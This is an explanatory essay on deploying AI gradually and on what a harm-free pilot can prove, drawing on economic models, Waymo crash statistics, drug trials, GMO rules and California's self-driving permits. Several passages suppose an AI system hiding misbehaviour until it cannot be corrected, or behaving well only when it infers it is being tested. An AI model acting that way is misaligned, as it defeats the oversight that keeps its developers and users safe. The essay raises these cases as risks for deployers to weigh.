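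dμ/dt = −rμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so r is 0.05. After ten years without a disaster, μ falls to 13%, after twenty to 8%, and after forty to 3%. The starting figure is a judgement. They doubled a 10% median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to include lesser misuses as well.

At any moment, a sector should switch to the new technology if its current gain from switching exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times everything it would lose by being stuck. Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore switch first. With half of all sectors unable to switch back, and damage between one and five times a sector's output, full adoption takes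 about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

It can make sense to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a society that can't get rid of a fast-improving technology is stuck with fast-growing harm. A stream of harm that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year, discounted at 4%, has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. Second, a faster-growing technology brings more of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them.

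The difference is so large partly because 3.8% is close to the 4% discount rate, and adoption in the model falls to zero as the two rates meet. The result is too sensitive to that gap to be used as a real timetable. It also depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption, although even a chance of large damage lengthens the delay.

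The case for gradual adoption assumes that evidence arrives no matter how few sectors have switched. Under the same assumption, holding back doesn't prevent the disaster and only limits how many sectors it traps. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

That is reasonable for something like AI-aided cyberattacks, since criminals can use a model against a hospital that has never adopted AI. It fits badly with the authors' own illustration of irreversibility, the use of chatbots in secondary schools. If no school uses a tutor for twenty years, the quiet tells nobody whether tutors harm learning. Early adoption might settle that question, but Acemoglu and Lensman point out that it may also raise the risk. (Koh and Sanguanmoo propose adaptive speed limits, which a later section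 explains.)

### What nobody can take back

Irreversibility is an assumption in both models, and Gans explicitly leaves out its cause. For a real AI system, the cause matters because it determines what the deployer could do about irreversibility beforehand.

A company cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training that determine how it behaves. If the company runs the model only on its own servers, it can change or withdraw it in an afternoon. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, anyone could download, modify and share them, and DeepSeek could not change or recall those copies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) describes safety engineering as a cycle in which evaluating risks guides the choice of safeguards, sometimes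 leads to changes in the product itself, and continues after release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer carry out this cycle for copies outside its control.

The publisher also loses much of the information meant to justify deployment, because it has no logs of what people do on their own machines. But independent researchers can examine the model directly and may find faults that its developer missed or preferred not to look for. People can also run the model privately, or keep using it if the company closes. And if equally capable weights are already public, publishing another set may add little to the risk that already exists.

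The developer can usually host the model first and publish the weights later. In the tutor example, with a 30% probability of harm, the plan is worth +0.13 if the developer hosts the model for a period first and −0.95 if it publishes immediately. To make up the difference, immediate publication would have to bring extra benefits worth 1.08, which is more than the tutor yields in a period. However, hosting only shows how people use the model with its safeguards on, and people who have the weights can remove those safeguards. Before publication, somebody has to remove them in private and test what the model will do.

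**Injuries and deaths.** A deployer may be able to withdraw a system but cannot undo an injury or death it has caused. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, which the company disputes. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. These controls may protect other children, so the information can have value in the economists' sense, but the family gets none of that value. In Gans's model such harm is part of d in the first period, and all of it occurs before the planner learns anything.

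**Leaked data and capability.** A deployer can make a release irreversible without intending to. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. An assessment of a restricted release should therefore include the chance that the weights become public. In the tutor example, a 12% chance was enough to eliminate the gain. Leaks of personal data can also be permanent, because a medical history can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a leaked card number.

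Schools, firms and agencies reorganize around a system and come to depend on it, until withdrawing it would itself do serious damage. Because this happens gradually, a deployer may not notice when the deployment can no longer be undone. Individual users can also become attached quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5, then restored the old model for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Withdrawal would be much harder for a ministry that has spent five years designing lessons around an AI tutor and has stopped hiring people to do the work without it.

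A whole industry can become dependent in the same way. Gans points to nuclear power, where designs chosen on military criteria shaped the later technology, making it less safe and efficient than it could have been. He fears that by the time today's AI designs prove harmful, the alternatives will be too far behind to replace them. He proposes publicly funding other designs while the dominant one is still ahead. He also proposes storing historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, in case AI-generated forgeries make it impossible to tell which records are genuine. This only works if someone does it before the forgeries spread.

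### Harms that leave nobody to learn

After any of these losses, someone is left who can learn from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error can't be used at all for human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover, because people would have no chance to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time.

If the harm ends everything, the value of the information is zero in decision-theoretic terms. In the previous section's example, with a 1% chance of a harm of 150, the second period added 0.89 to the plan's expected value. None of that gain would come from learning in this case. A planner who ignored the evidence would expect the same 0.89, because she still has a choice only if the tutor is safe, and then she would continue either way.

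Only its benefits can then justify the release. The tutor's expected benefits over two periods are 1.89, and the expected loss is 1% of whatever the catastrophe would destroy. The plan therefore fails if the catastrophe would destroy more than 189 times what the tutor yields in one period at full scale. It's hard to believe that everything people have, or ever will have, is worth less than that.

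Supporters of early deployment reasonably reply that they expect smaller failures in weaker systems to come before any that could cause human extinction, and to show what would go wrong in stronger systems. Engineers in many fields learn this way. If it works for AI, information from deployment can reduce even the largest risks.

Learning from small failures works best when they have the same cause as the large one. Space shuttles had returned from earlier flights with damage to the rubber seals in their booster rockets. This was a very good warning, but NASA kept flying, and in January 1986 a seal failed completely on *Challenger*, which broke up, killing its crew of seven. A chatbot that gets a date wrong offers no comparable warning about an AI system that could take control of a power grid, because fixing the chatbot's memory for dates does not reduce the other danger.

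The small failures also have to come early enough, and they may not always do so. If abilities jump from one model to the next, as Mowshowitz expects, the first system able to fail in a particular way may already be able to fail on a large scale. A system that could tell when misbehaviour would get it corrected might not misbehave until it could no longer be corrected. Developers can also remove a warning by training a model out of each visible misstep without finding its cause.

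The warnings must be more reliable when more is at stake. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of catastrophe, but that warnings sometimes let the planner prevent it while keeping the first period's benefits. If the loss would be 1,000, the plan breaks even only if the warnings prevent about 81% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the loss would be 10,000, they must prevent 98%. Nobody has a long enough record of AI warnings to support a figure like that, and a few incidents that developers caught in time would not be enough evidence for it.

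The Hugging Face incident is a more useful small failure than a wrong date because it is close to what people fear from more capable agents. It gives developers something specific to investigate in systems they could still shut down. But because it came out of a test, not a public release, it supports watching agents closely inside the company and does little to justify giving them to more users.

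## What a period without visible harm proves

In Gans's model, the share of schools using the tutor determines how much a first period without visible harm should reassure the planner. A real deployer has to work out how much reassurance such a period justifies. A company that has logged ten thousand conversations without a serious incident has learned something, though probably less than one would expect from so many conversations.

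### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system has the same probability p of causing some harm, and one use has no bearing on the next. The probability that n uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a quiet record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies:

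(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives pn ≈ 3.0, or:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With no harm in n uses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

A pilot of 10,000 uses with no visible harm is therefore consistent with a harm rate as high as about one in 3,300. If the company then releases the system and people use it a billion times, that rate would mean about 300,000 harms. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero, but the pilot alone can't distinguish a system with that rate from a harmless one.

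The rule also gives the size of pilot a deployer would need. To be confident that a billion uses will cause less than one harm on average, the deployer would first have to observe three billion uses with no visible harm, which is three times as many as in the deployment the pilot was supposed to justify. For harms so bad that even one is too many, assurance has to come from other sources, such as tests designed to provoke the failure or limits on what the system can do.

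Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the top of that range, about 214 million miles would be enough.

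Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires covering 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

### What Waymo's record can establish

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

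At least one person died during those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo car doesn't seem to have been at fault, but Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, for its own cars and for human drivers. Even if this were the only death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate. Deaths alone therefore can't yet show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the company doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

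Lesser injuries are common enough to count. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three instead of 58. The human figures come from police records for non-freeway roads, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

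Three of the five areas had no serious crashes at all, so the rule of three applies to them directly:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

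Waymo lists each of these as a 100% reduction, but they are very different pieces of evidence. In Los Angeles, the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta it is above the human rate, and average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of an equally clean record. Austin is borderline. (A two-sided confidence interval uses 3.7 in place of 3, which would bring Austin's bound up to roughly the human rate.)

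These are a company's figures about its own product, although it publishes the data behind them. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, uses the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Many of the reports described bumps too minor for a driver to mention to anyone, so the researchers read all 736 relevant accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person might have called in 22% of the cases, and they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

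On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The comparison covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and 222 billion driven by humans, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the organization's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

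Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their study period, but after 50 million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as six deaths per 100 million miles, at least four times the human rate. The 68% reduction in ordinary crashes is much better evidence of safety than the absence of deaths.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers had already found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Another 264 million miles changed that figure by two percentage points, though they did allow Waymo to count serious injuries and distinguish between types of crash. A deployer can therefore learn nearly all it needs about a common harm while the deployment is still small. To justify expanding the deployment for the information it would generate, the deployer has to name a rarer harm it still hopes to measure.

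### When early uses are unlike later ones

The rule of three applies only if the uses already observed are a fair sample of those to come. In a staged rollout they usually aren't, because the deployer chooses who gets access first.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to assess 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI, including deploying powerful models in stages. Experts liked that staged deployment could catch problems early, with time to adapt the safeguards. But some warned that early stages could miss risks that emerge only at a larger scale or with more diverse users, that bad actors could wait for the full release, and that missing a major risk would create false assurance. They raised these doubts even though their instructions were to assume competent execution and a competent regulator.

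Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures as priorities, including independent audits and risk assessments before deployment, but not staged deployment. This is weak evidence against staged deployment, since the survey measured opinions and only 8% of the respondents worked in industry. The summaries of the comments also don't give the number of experts who raised each objection. Still, the objections describe real failures of the sampling assumption.

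A system's early users are often the company's own staff, business customers or enthusiasts, who may be better than most people at spotting its mistakes. Suppose 1% of eventual users are unusually vulnerable, such as teenagers in a mental health crisis. A perfectly representative pilot of 10,000 uses would include about 100 uses by this group, and 100 uses without visible harm are still consistent with harm in 3% of cases. Out of a billion later uses, 10 million would be theirs, so all 300,000 harms that the pilot can't rule out could fall on this group. If the pilot admitted only adults, its results would give no upper limit on the possible harm to teenagers.

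Repeated use by the same people also makes a pilot look larger than it is. Ten thousand conversations might come from 100 people who each had 100. If the harm depends mainly on the person, as it might when a chatbot encourages a delusion, the company has 100 independent observations, not 10,000.

Misuse is a worse problem because misusers respond to the rollout. Unlike an illness in a drug trial, a fraudster can easily wait until a model is available without identity checks. If the company has vetted its first customers, the absence of fraud among them mostly shows that the vetting worked. To learn about misuse before a general release, the company needs people to attack the system.

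Some harms take time to appear. If a harm appears three months after use and the pilot runs at a steady pace for six months, only the first half of its uses could have produced visible harm by the end, so the upper bound on the harm rate doubles. If the harm takes a year to appear, the pilot provides no evidence about it, however many people take part.

Other harms depend on how many people use the system at once. Suppose a company releases an AI trading agent to 1% of its customers and nothing goes wrong. That result is still consistent with an average of three harms at that scale. If harm rises in proportion to the number of agents, full release could then cause 300. But if harm arises when two agents react to each other, a hundred times as many agents make about ten thousand times as many pairs, and full release could cause 30,000. Some social effects don't occur at small scale. A ministry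 that tries an AI tutor in a few schools will learn little about how employers will interpret exam results once every applicant has had one.

The system may also change, and a bound applies only to the version that people used. If a company updates its model every month and use stays level, a year without visible harm provides only one month's evidence about the current version. The upper bound for that version is therefore twelve times as high as it would be if the model hadn't changed all year. If an update is minor, the company can reasonably carry over some confidence from the previous version, but the rule of three doesn't justify doing so.

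The same applies when a system starts operating in a new setting. Waymo's safety comparison covers city streets but not freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites. Even a long record on city streets could not have shown how the cars would handle construction sites on freeways.

If a system behaves differently when it infers that someone is testing it, its good behavior under observation may not predict how it behaves later.

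### Getting better evidence from a rollout

Most of these problems are easier to reduce before a rollout than to correct afterwards. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that researchers who deploy AI in hospitals, charities and public services should adopt the standards of medical and economic trials. They value pilots for showing whether a system works in practice and what obstacles a larger trial will meet. But they think a pilot's data usually can't support firm conclusions about effects, because the pilot is small and its organisers keep adjusting it. A deployer that wants to report that its pilot was safe therefore has to design it as a trial.

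The simplest evaluation compares results before and after launch, and it can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose average marks were rising by two points a year before schools adopted the tutor, and rose by only one point in the year after. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the tutor raised marks by one point. But if the old trend would have continued without the tutor, it lowered them by one point. Wilder and Zhou recommend at least projecting the earlier trend forward, and preferably following a comparison group of similar people or places without the system.

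The choice of comparison also determines what a deployer can claim. Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are better than a sober driver in a modern car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the car therefore explains little of the gap. To compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles those people drive, and it doesn't have those figures.

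If the ministry lets schools volunteer for the tutor, the keenest will probably go first, and their results will reflect their enthusiasm as well as the tutor. Drawing lots avoids this problem. If every school will eventually get the tutor, the lottery decides only the order, which makes it easier to defend, and the schools still waiting serve as the comparison group. But that group shrinks with each step of the rollout and finally disappears, so to detect slow harms the ministry has to leave long gaps between steps or hold some schools back for longer.

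The lottery should assign the tutor to whole schools rather than individual pupils, because classmates share teachers and may share the tutor. That makes the number of schools matter far more than the number of pupils. Suppose a harmful tutor lowers marks by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 46th, and differences between schools account for 15% of the variation in marks. If 100 pupils in each school take the exam, the ministry needs about 250 schools with the tutor and 250 without for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. Testing ten times as many pupils in each school would only reduce the number of schools needed in each group to about 240.

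With 60 schools in each group, the chance of detecting harm falls to 28%. The planner began with a 30% probability that the tutor was harmful and will expand only if that drops below 20%. Finding no harm in the larger trial would lower it to about 8%, but finding none in the smaller one would lower it only to 24%, so the smaller trial couldn't change her decision. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to do this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before they start.

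A ministry that examines 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which the tutor affects, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparently significant effect. A company hoping for good news could publish that one and ignore the rest. Wilder and Zhou therefore want researchers to register their outcomes and methods publicly before collecting data. They also want researchers to justify their choice of outcomes, because deployers tend to measure whatever their software already records. A tutor's logs record how long pupils used it and how many exercises they finished, but the ministry needs results from a test that pupils take without the tutor.

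Supporters of learning by deploying hope to discover harms that nobody foresaw, but such harms can't be registered as outcomes in advance. The ministry can judge the tutor on the registered outcomes and separately search the remaining data freely, registering anything alarming as an outcome for the next group of schools. Wilder and Zhou also accept unplanned analyses, provided that researchers label them and readers treat them with more suspicion.

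The deployer should search for harm without waiting for complaints, because a complaint arrives only if someone notices the harm, connects it with the system and takes the trouble to report it. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may never learn that it was involved, and a pupil can't easily tell that she would have learned more from a teacher. If only a share q of harms is reported, the upper bound on the rate of harm becomes 3/(qn). With a tenth reported, 10,000 uses without a complaint are consistent with up to about one harm in 330 uses, or three million in a billion.

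Harm from driving is unusually easy to spot. Waymo's sensors detect very slight contact, and federal rules require operators to report crashes. In 41% of the collisions in Waymo's data, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. Few AI systems cause such visible damage, so deployers have to look for harm. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no harm, they can put a limit of one in 1,000 on harm that a careful reader would recognise, whether or not any user complained. To find harm that doesn't show in a conversation, the deployer has to follow up a random sample of users and compare them with similar people who didn't use the system. Several experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues also proposed A/B tests of models in active use, in which the company gives users different versions and compares their outcomes.

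The deployer also needs to know how much use produced any harm the search finds. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares two ways of tracking incidents with autonomous vehicles. The monthly number of incidents rose slightly, while the number per million miles fell, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance. A growing chatbot service could likewise receive more complaints every month while becoming safer. It could also receive no complaints from a group of users because they had stopped using it.

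## How medicine, gene technology and self-driving cars raise exposure in stages

A small pilot can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, so a deployer who wants to learn about them has to expose more people. Raising exposure in stages limits the damage if the deployer learns what they need to know from each stage before starting the next. Drug developers have worked this way for decades, European law requires it for genetically modified organisms, and California applies it to driverless vehicles.

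### The phases of a drug trial

A developer first tests a drug on cells and animals. Trials in people then run in phases, each designed to answer a different question. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the top of each range, assuming that everyone takes the drug and that every harm is noticed.

| Phase | Main question | People typically exposed | Harm rate that a clean record still allows |
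|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | 1 in 33 |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | Up to about 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | 300 to 3,000, sometimes many more | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 (after approval) | What happens over years, in ordinary patients? | Thousands to millions | 3 in a million, for a million patients |

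Phase 1 reveals very little about rare harms, because its purpose is to find a dose. Researchers usually start from the highest dose that caused no observable harm in animals, convert it to the equivalent human dose, and divide the result by at least ten. They give this dose to a small group, review the results, and give the next group a higher dose.

Many cancer trials raise the dose by a rule called 3+3. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three reacts. Two reactions at the same dose end the increases. This is a real stop rule because the researchers fix it before anyone takes the drug, but it is crude. A dose that causes serious reactions in 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing, and one that causes them in 50%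 has a 17% chance. The rule is tolerable because the next dose is only a little higher and the researchers keep monitoring patients, so they have a good chance of catching the mistake at the next dose.

A volunteer can leave a trial at any time, and the company, the doctor in charge, the regulator or an ethics committee can end it. Large trials usually also have an independent monitoring committee, which can see who received the drug and who received a placebo, while the doctors and patients cannot. The committee needs a statistical rule for stopping, agreed beforehand, because it examines the results repeatedly. If it checked a drug with no effect five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it would have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Many trials therefore require far stronger evidence at the early checks than at the end.

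After approval, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. This works well when a drug causes a rare condition that has few other causes, but badly when it makes a common condition more common. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, and a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with a rival drug, but Merck suggested that this was because the rival protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people found roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as with a placebo. More than 80 million people had taken the drug by then, but without a placebo group for comparison, their use of it had revealed less about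 this risk than the trial did.

### TGN1412

A trial can follow the phases and still expose people too quickly within one of them. On 13 March 2006, a clinic at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. The company TeGenero hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, a type of immune cell. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated.

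The staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes, but the first symptoms took about an hour to appear. By the time the first man fell ill, nearly all the men had received theirs. All six men on the drug had a cytokine storm, in which the immune system releases too many inflammatory signals, and all were critically ill within 16 hours. The two men on placebo had no such reaction, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, and the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, suspended the trial. All six survived, but the Royal Statistical Society (2007) reported long-term consequences for some of them.

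The number of further people exposed before the first warning is roughly the time the harm takes to appear divided by the time between doses. Here the harm took 60 minutes to appear and the infusions were 10 minutes apart, which gives an estimate of six people. If the staff had left two hours between infusions, only the first man would have fallen ill. Even a one-day gap would have added only a week to a development programme that normally takes years.

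The MHRA's first inquiry blamed an unpredicted effect of the drug and found no fault with how the clinic ran the trial. *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* quotes Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, who thought the regulator was "covering its back". He argued that giving the drug to the volunteers one at a time could have spared some of them.

A group of experts led by Gordon Duff then recommended that researchers testing drugs of this type give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction before treating anybody else, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. European guidance adopted the idea in 2007. Researchers now often give one person the drug and another a placebo, then wait until at least the next day to dose the rest of the group.

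Dosing one person first protects the second volunteer, but the first volunteer's safety still depends on the choice of dose. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, criticises the developers for doing too few tests on human cells and giving too little weight to slight warning signs in the monkeys. It also concludes that calculating the dose from a safe level in animals had "proved dangerously wrong", since a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the drug's target may have made the drug far more potent in people. *Living in LALA land?*, a later retrospective, suggests that researchers also underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to different cells.

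The Duff group's final report called for a broader approach to calculating doses and for outside advice on riskier drugs, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. Developers of such drugs now also estimate the smallest dose likely to have an effect in people, and start there if it is lower than the dose given by other methods. When a Russian company later tested the same antibody, it started at a thousandth of the London dose and increased it gradually. None of its volunteers had a cytokine storm.

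A trial in Rennes, France, showed in January 2016 that neither precaution is enough when harm builds up over time. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses or smaller daily doses of BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, without serious harm. In the group taking a higher daily dose, one man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The next morning, staff gave the other five in his group another dose. The first man died a week later, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. The gap between groups had been long enough to reveal the harms the researchers expected, but not this one, and dosing did not automatically stop at the first sign of it. When European regulators revised their guidance in 2017, they asked researchers to write explicit stopping rules into their plans.

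### Modified organisms

Pollen from a genetically modified plant can't be recalled once it has spread, whereas a doctor can stop giving people a drug. EU Directive 2001/18, the main European law on releasing genetically modified organisms, therefore adopts a step-by-step principle. A developer may reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of its release only if evidence from earlier steps shows that the next one can be taken safely.

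A new crop starts in a laboratory or greenhouse, under separate rules for contained use. To grow it in a field, the developer needs permission from the national authority and must assess whether the plant could spread, pass its genes to wild relatives or harm other species. The trial usually keeps some containment, such as a wide gap between the crop and related plants. To sell the crop, the developer must submit the results for approval at European level, where other member states can object. Approval lasts at most ten years and comes with a monitoring plan. A developer that learns of a new risk at any stage must act on it and inform the authority, which can then change or end the release.

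Britain's farm-scale evaluations, which began in 1999, show what a larger step can add. They tested beet, maize and oilseed rape modified to survive a weedkiller. Earlier work had given little reason to think the plants themselves would harm wildlife, but it couldn't show how farmers' spraying would affect the countryside. Researchers split some 60 to 70 fields of each crop in half and sowed the modified variety on one side and a conventional one on the other. The modified beet and rape left fewer weeds and weed seeds, which feed farmland birds and insects, while the modified maize left more. These differences came from the farmers' spraying, so a greenhouse trial could not have revealed them. In 2004 the British government opposed growing the beet and rape commercially as they had been grown in the trials, and accepted the maize in principle.

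**Gene drives.** The step-by-step principle assumes that a field trial stays roughly the size its organisers choose. An organism normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. If q is the drive's share of the gene copies in a population and c is the proportion of cases in which the copying works, the share in the next generation is:

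q + cq(1 − q)

With c = 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% reaches 14% after four generations and 98% after nine, whereas an ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Malaria mosquitoes can go through nine generations in less than a year. A real drive would spread more slowly, because insects do not mix perfectly, the drive may weaken its carriers, and some insects will become resistant to it. But if it spreads at all, a drive released in a few insects can reach many more without anybody deciding to expand the release.

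In the AI tutor example, the closely monitored pilot in a tenth of schools was worth 0.36 if the ministry could withdraw the tutor and 0.28 if it couldn't. If the tutor instead spread by itself to every school in the second period, the same pilot would be worth −0.50, because the ministry would learn just as much but have no decision left to make.

Developers of gene drives can still learn a lot from contained experiments. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive aimed at female fertility had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Cage experiments can't show what would happen to the mosquito's predators or how the drive would fare across a whole region.

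One way to fill the gap is to release related insects without a gene drive. The research project Target Malaria released sterile modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2019 and a second strain without a drive in August 2025, shortly before the government halted the project's work there. Such releases can show how far modified mosquitoes fly and how long they survive, but they can't test a gene drive's ability to spread through a wild population, which is what makes it dangerous.

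The other way is to change the organism. Some proposed gene drives spread only once they exceed a certain share of the population, so a small release would die out. Others would lose a necessary component over the generations and stop. These designs would make a real field trial possible again, if they work as intended outside the laboratory. The step-by-step rule can't work without them, because a regulator can't decide whether to allow the next step if the drive will spread regardless.

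### California's permits

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new autonomous vehicle rules that allow heavy driverless trucks in the state for the first time. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment.

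California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for testing, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets those for commercial use. All three permits require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

| Permit | Miles needed first (cars) | Miles needed first (heavy trucks) | Other evidence |
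|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads | None on public roads | Tests in controlled conditions like those on the road; trained drivers |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver | Records of system failures, crashes and hard braking; remote support; a plan for emergency services |
| Driverless commercial deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver | Records of crashes, hard braking and vehicles stuck in traffic; tests that satisfy the DMV about the risk |

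A company can't charge passengers during either testing stage. According to an analysis by the law firm Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers, and the new rules don't change the commission's separate requirements.

The 50,000 miles for cars are far too few to measure how often they crash. Human drivers have about four crashes per million miles by Teoh and colleagues' measure. An average human driver would have an 82% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and a car that crashed five times as often would still have a 37% chance. The 500,000 miles for trucks are more useful. If trucks crashed at the same rate as cars, an average human driver would have about two crashes in that distance, and a system that crashed five times as often would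 have about ten.

The DMV can learn more from the records of smaller failures. Companies testing with a driver have to file monthly reports of every time the driver took over because the system had failed, even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened. A failure that occurs once every 500 miles would appear about 100 times in the first 50,000 miles, which is enough to see whether the system is improving. These counts are evidence about crashes only if the failures resemble the causes of crashes, and a company can still miss a failure that no driver noticed.

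The DMV has a lot of discretion in the final decision. It can consult outside experts, but it has to decide whether the company's testing shows that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules never define that phrase, as Covington points out, so nobody can tell in advance which testing records would fail.

The rules for stopping are similar. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately for an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. In most other cases it gives 15 days' notice for a testing permit and 30 for a deployment permit. It can also reduce the number of vehicles, restrict where and when they drive, or require a human driver on board again. Bringing back the driver is especially useful because it sends a company back a stage without ending the programme. The DMV had also suspended permits under the old rules, most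 notably those of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

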